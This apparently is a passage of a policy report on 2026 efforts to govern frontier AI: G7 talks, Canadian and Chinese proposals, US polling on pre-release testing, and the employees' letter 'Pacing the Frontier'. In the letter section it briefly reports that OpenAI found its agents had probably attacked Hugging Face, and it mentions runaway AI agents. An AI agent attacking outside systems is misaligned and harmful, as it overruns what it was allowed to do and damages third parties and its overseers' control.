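On 17 June 2026 the heads of the main American laboratories had lunch with the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, in the French resort of Evian. Amodei asked the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter", and Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies, according to Ya Libnan's *New global order* (2026). Altman suggested the international forum he later promoted in the press. The companies wanted common standards partly because following different rules in every country is expensive.

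The timing was awkward for anyone proposing American leadership, because five days earlier the Trump administration had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two best models. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, said the ban showed how vulnerable Europe and Canada would be if they lost access to advanced AI (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*).

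The French president, Emmanuel Macron, said regulation had become "imperative" and criticised the American restrictions. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, stressed that Europe and the United States shared an interest in cooperating, according to Financial Express' *Inside G7 Summit's AI talks*. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, wanted countries to depend less on a small number of companies. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that the lunch ended without binding commitments.

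The G7 leaders asked their finance ministers and central banks to assess how frontier AI models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, in a text published by the Prime Minister of Canada. They also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). They evidently considered access more urgent than a new body to test the models.

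Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argued that governments should accept the companies' offer, but that governments and civil society should help write the standards and companies should be required to follow them. Brookings also wanted the standards to cover how companies treat competitors and customers, for instance whether they give other developers fair access to computing power. Google and Meta are among Brookings' donors, though neither is likely to welcome this proposal.

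Brookings cited two financial precedents for enforcement. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989, writes standards against money laundering and blacklists countries that ignore them. The Basel Committee writes rules on how much capital banks must hold, and national regulators enforce them.

The Basel model is probably the more useful of the two for AI, because an international body could agree on tests without needing the power to punish anyone. But it works only if each country has a regulator that can apply the rules. The EU has one, but the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, does not. Including competition policy, as Brookings wants, would also make an agreement harder to reach, since governments that agree about biological weapons may disagree about how to treat Google.

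### Canada's board and China's alternative

In September Carney proposed a "technology stability board", modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the new board would evaluate models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. That work would be much more technical than the financial board's, and a board that could only make recommendations could not stop a release. Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reported that on 3 December Solomon called the board urgent but did not confirm that it would be created.

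Canada also joined a statement by 20 countries at the United Nations, among them Germany, Norway, South Africa and Turkey. They wanted to explore an international institution that could set standards, help with verification, and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. The same day, Trump told the UN that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Karadeglija (2026) in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*. Uuk reported that the EU renewed its push for a global agreement after the American midterms, hoping that a weaker Trump would be more open to one.

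ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* reported in July that China wants an organisation open to all countries and objects to one led by the United States. China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed a global AI cooperation organisation in 2025. China has an interest in an open organisation because it would have a say there, but not in a coalition of democracies.

But safety is also a good reason to include China, since a coalition without it could not require tests of Chinese models such as Kimi K3. Members of an open organisation, however, would hesitate to share detailed findings about how a model can hack or help make a weapon, because their rivals could use them. They could still agree on which dangers to test for and when to warn other governments.

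In September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, Axios reported. The channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other. It does not commit either country to testing its models or accepting the other's judgement of them.

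### Would allies accept an American judge?

Nguyen and colleagues expect the EU, Britain, South Korea and Japan to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as the authority on international standards. European governments would have to trust both the American companies that fund it and the administration that supervises it. The June export controls and the September request to withhold models from Britain give them reason to doubt that the US government would keep safety decisions separate from its commercial and strategic interests.

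Reciprocity is another difficulty. Andrew Puzder, the American ambassador to the EU, supported cooperation on AI but said his country would not let others regulate its companies so heavily that they lost their lead over China, according to Calea Europeană's *UE pledează pentru adoptarea unor norme globale privind inteligența artificială*. Under Hassabis's plan, a body funded by OpenAI and Google could eventually keep the French company Mistral out of the American market. France would find that hard to accept while the United States resisted European checks on OpenAI and Google.

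Allies also have practical reasons to accept a US-led body. Most frontier models are American, few governments could afford to test them all, and seeing each model early would help allies protect their hospitals and banks. Nguyen and colleagues propose reserving seats for allied governments from the start. These seats would give allies information and some influence over the tests, but would matter less if the White House could still decide which countries received a model.

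Allies could use an American body's test results while keeping the right to run their own tests and block a model at home, much as other countries have done with aircraft. For decades they largely relied on the FAA's judgement of American planes. But after the second Boeing 737 MAX crash in March 2019, China and the EU grounded the plane before the FAA did, and the European regulator later made its own checks before letting it fly again. The EU already has the legal power to test and block AI models, though its unit of 36 people could repeat only a few of the American tests. Britain has the testers but would need a law giving it those powers.

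## What do the public and AI companies' employees want?

Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters that someone outside AI companies should test powerful AI models before release. The polls are less clear about who should do the testing and how much voters care. More than a thousand AI company employees appealed to the government in July 2026, but they did not ask for a regulator.

### What pollsters have asked about testing and approval

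In January 2025, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which advocates AI safety rules, asked 1,228 people the poll question closest to licensing. It asked about requiring both safety measures for advanced models and approval from a government board before deployment. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reported that 73% supported this, 7% preferred no regulation and 20% were unsure. Because the question combined two policies, people who wanted safety measures but no approval board had no option that matched their view.

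Most other polls have asked about testing or standards, which is a smaller commitment. In October 2025 the progressive group Demand Progress (2025) asked 2,000 adults whether AI companies should "be required to prove their systems are safe before releasing them to the public". Of these, 76% said yes and 12% said no. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release.

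Support was higher still in two polls from 2026. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reported that 89% of 1,690 adults supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. Verasight, a polling firm, paid for this June survey itself. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that in September, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it.

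Verasight also found that 80% of respondents supported letting the federal government block the release of an AI system "found to pose a risk". That wording implies that someone has already established the risk, and it doesn't specify how serious the risk must be. Anthropic and its critics disagreed about both points in October.

British opinion looks similar. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a survey of about 3,500 people in 2025. In it, 88% thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm to the public, though this question also presupposed the risk.

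### How the wording changes the answers

Answers to Verasight's June survey depended heavily on whether people could say they didn't know. Everyone in the sample either supported or opposed independent review. But when Verasight asked who should have the final say if the government and a company disagree about safety, 49% chose the government, 16% chose the companies and 35% were not sure. Verasight also asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge whether a model was safe, about a week after the government had restricted two Anthropic models, and 56% said they didn't know enough to have an opinion. Many people evidently support a blocking power in principle but have no view on how officials should use it.

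The alternative that a poll offers to a ban matters at least as much. The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). When the only choices were no regulation and a temporary ban on more powerful AI, voters chose the ban by 63% to 17%. When the alternative to the ban was mandatory safety standards, 66% chose the standards and 21% chose the ban.

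In the same survey, respondents preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%. But the no-regulation option put all responsibility for illegal activity on users, which few opponents of a regulator support. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, for example, wants officials to enforce existing laws against the laboratories. AIPI's question about government review is closer to the dispute in Washington. Voters preferred required review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%.

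Pollsters often mention a drawback of regulation, but usually one that many people would not mind. Quinnipiac told respondents that safety standards might slow AI development. In the same poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, so many of them may have seen slower development as a benefit. Pollsters could test support better by mentioning higher taxes to pay for the regulator, or a delay in getting a tool that people want to use.

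Mentioning China seems to change the answers less than one might expect. In December 2025, Fox News asked registered voters to choose between careful development and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, and about 8 in 10 chose careful development (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In May 2026, Fox News asked whether regulation should prioritize protecting the public or promoting innovation, and 80% chose protecting the public (Fox News, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). The two questions differ in other ways, so comparing them is only a rough test of the effect of mentioning China.

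When pollsters ask about China separately, people can favor both safety and staying ahead. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a Bloomberg article on the Quinnipiac poll of 1,202 adults, reported that 81% put safety before innovation, while 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China. According to the article, the poll did not make clear which goal people ranked higher. None of these questions asked voters whether they would accept a 30-day review if it shortened American companies' lead of a few months, the choice Zuckerberg and Hassabis disagree about.

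Naming a specific danger can make people more willing to support a rule. In Demand Progress's published results, the question about proving safety comes right after one about AI being used to make weapons or blackmail people. If respondents saw the questions in that order, some probably still had weapons in mind when they answered the one about proving safety.

But listing dangers does not guarantee high support. The AI Policy Institute (2026) asked about government tests for whether models could help with cyberattacks, bioweapons or nuclear attacks. Only 59% supported this national-security testing, the lowest share for any of the eight versions of oversight it compared. Support was higher among Republicans (65%) than Democrats (56%). Some Democrats may have liked the tests but not the administration that would run them.

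Some researchers try to reduce the effect of wording by giving people background information first. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) told respondents that AI programs had given incorrect information, made flawed decisions and treated some groups unfairly. The university's security research centre, CISSM, reported that 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats then supported testing AI programs before use. Overall support had barely changed since 2024. The briefing was mostly about errors and bias, so the survey is weaker evidence of what people think about the most dangerous frontier models.

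### Do advocates' polls exaggerate support?

Advocacy groups paid for many of these polls, but their polls do not generally show higher support than those of established pollsters. AIPI found 71% support for mandatory safety testing before release, well below the 89% support for independent review that Verasight found. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants compulsory standards, surveyed Republican voters in May 2026. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) reports that 71% preferred mandatory testing, 17% voluntary testing and 12% no testing before release. AIPI's survey found almost the same share of Republicans, 72%, in favor of mandatory testing.

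The sponsors' influence is easier to see in which results they emphasise. AIPI highlights that only 16% of voters would bar states from regulating AI. On the same question, 20% said they would let states set their own rules indefinitely, but half would let them regulate only until Congress passes a federal law. Many in that last group might accept a federal law that overrides state rules, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have done. To its credit, AIPI published its full questionnaire, so readers can check such claims.

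AIPI also says that partisan differences are negligible. That is true of most of its questions about testing, but less true of some polls about regulation in general:

| Pollster and date | What people supported | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, January 2025 | Safety measures and approval by a government board | 74% | 74% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory safety testing before release | 72% | 72% |
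| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A formal review process before release | 66% | 64% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Standards led by government, not companies | 61% | 67% |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Protecting the public over promoting innovation | 77% | 83% |

By contrast, Verasight's *91% of U.S. Voters Want AI Regulated* (2026) found in April that 65% of Democrats and 51% of Republicans wanted "significant" regulation. The gap was wider in Georgia in October, when a telephone poll asked 1,000 likely voters whether the government should do more to regulate AI, rather than companies regulating themselves. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgians want government to regulate AI; most oppose data centers* (2026) reported that 82% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans said it should.

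Trump rejected new guardrails in September, a few weeks before the Georgia poll, and this may have influenced some Republicans. But Verasight's poll had already found the 14-point gap in April, so his statements can't be the whole explanation. Republicans seem to agree with Democrats more about testing than about how much the government should regulate.

Comparing AI review to the review of new drugs may also divide the parties. When AIPI asked voters to choose between a formal review like the one for new drugs and a lighter approach, 68% chose the review. On what appears to be the same question, the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reported support from 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans. The parties were only two points apart on AIPI's plainer question about a formal review process.

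### Who should be in charge?

People agree much less about who should oversee AI than about whether anyone should. Gallup found that 54% thought the government should write the rules for AI companies and 53% thought companies should write a shared set together. Only 16% would let each company write its own. The first two figures add up to more than 100%, so some people must have chosen both. An industry-funded body under federal supervision, like the one Hassabis proposed, might suit those people.

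Fox News found a similar division in its May survey of 1,002 registered voters. 54% thought the technology industry should have a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI, and 51% thought the federal government should. In April, Verasight asked 2,840 voters to pick who should be responsible for AI safety, and 43% picked the companies, 28% the government and 26% an independent third party.

These answers don't show that voters want to leave decisions to the companies. A person can hold a carmaker responsible for building safe cars and still want the government to order recalls. In Verasight's June survey, 43% thought the rules AI companies had proposed for themselves were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Much of the public would probably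 start out distrusting a body that depends on those leaders for money.

### How much does AI matter to voters?

Someone can support a safety rule without caring enough for it to affect their vote. In the Fox News survey, 40% called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% very urgent. But people who answer such a question don't have to say whether AI is more urgent than the cost of living or health care.

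The same problem affects an Associated Press-NORC poll from October. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About as many said the same about protecting workers, compared with slightly under half for competing with China. These results help rank goals for AI policy, but not AI against other political issues.

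In the exit poll from the November midterms, a majority called AI and data centres an important factor in their vote. But data centres are unpopular for local reasons that have little to do with testing models. In Georgia, 61% of likely voters opposed building more of them. Nationally, 72% told Quinnipiac they would oppose one in their community, up from 65% in March. Votes for a candidate who opposed a data centre are therefore not necessarily evidence of support for a regulator.

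Voters who did care about AI safety may not have known which party to choose. The Los Angeles Times reported that few Americans thought either party had an advantage on AI, although 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it. AIPI found that 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue, but this doesn't show how important AI was to them.

Some evidence suggests that the most active voters care more about AI regulation. In Verasight's April survey, 71% of primary voters wanted significant regulation, compared with 59% of general-election voters and 50% of non-voters. Since primary voters choose the candidates, politicians may feel more pressure than national averages suggest. To measure that pressure, pollsters would have to ask voters to name their most important issue without mentioning AI first.

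### The employees' letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI companies might soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then grow faster than people could understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

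The signatories wanted the means to slow all the companies down later, because a laboratory that slows down alone could lose its position to a less careful competitor. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explained that the laboratories wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules. A regulator could do this, but the letter mentions neither a regulator nor pre-release review.

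An appeal to Washington for a way to slow AI had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 later, according to the blogger Simon Willison. *Pacing the Frontier*, by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), includes a copy of the list from the first day. Of the 1,134 people on it, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Nearly a quarter signed anonymously. The names included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, as well as recruiters and salespeople.

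OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. OpenAI said the world might at some point need to pace AI development and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language. At those two companies, at least, the letter was therefore evidence that managers and many of their researchers agreed on a cautious request, not a protest by staff against their employers.

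### What the letter can show about staff opinion

The signatories chose to sign, so the letter can't show what share of all employees agree with it. Andrew Trask, whom thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quoted, compared the signatures on the first evening with the number of employees on LinkedIn:

| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | about 10,200 |
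| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | about 10,500 |
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | about 5,600 |

These shares are rough minimums for support. An employee who didn't sign may have disagreed, but may also have missed the letter, disliked petitions or worried about a manager's reaction. The differences between companies are hard to interpret because Anthropic's chief executive signed, which may have encouraged his staff, and the organisers seem to have focused on senior people. An anonymous survey of randomly chosen employees would be much better evidence of what staff think.

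The signatories also wanted different things. Dean Ball, by then at OpenAI, said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent not to have a plan. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Jason Wolfe, also at OpenAI, wanted to start with more domestic transparency about how companies train their models and use them internally. Several bills in Congress would require something close to what Wolfe wanted, while an indefinite ban would go far beyond any plan the laboratories have published.

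They could all sign because the letter was carefully worded. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, accused the letter's writers of playing down that danger. thezvi agreed that the language was mild but thought a blunter letter would have attracted fewer and less prominent people. He is probably right, but because the wording is so mild, a signature is little evidence of which policy the person would support.

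### The warnings by Coxon and Chughtai

Two of the July signatories went further in September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and said that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". On 14 September Bilal Chughtai, a former safety researcher at Google DeepMind, said that AI could kill everyone and that "we might be running out of time to avoid this outcome", Taha reported. Amodei had published his essay on slowing down two days earlier. Trump dismissed the calls for tighter control of AI as "hoaxes".

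There is little reason to doubt that Coxon meant what he said, because resigning is a bigger sacrifice than signing a letter that one's employer supports. But his prediction could still be wrong, and the views of two people who resigned don't show what the thousands who stayed think. The warnings would be more useful to a regulator if they included evidence that outsiders could check, such as test results or examples of ignored safety rules.

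Employees who have such evidence may be reluctant to publish it while they still work at an AI lab. California's SB 53 already protects some employees who report serious dangers. In AIPI's June survey, 70% of Republicans and 68% of Democrats supported whistleblower protections for people at AI companies.
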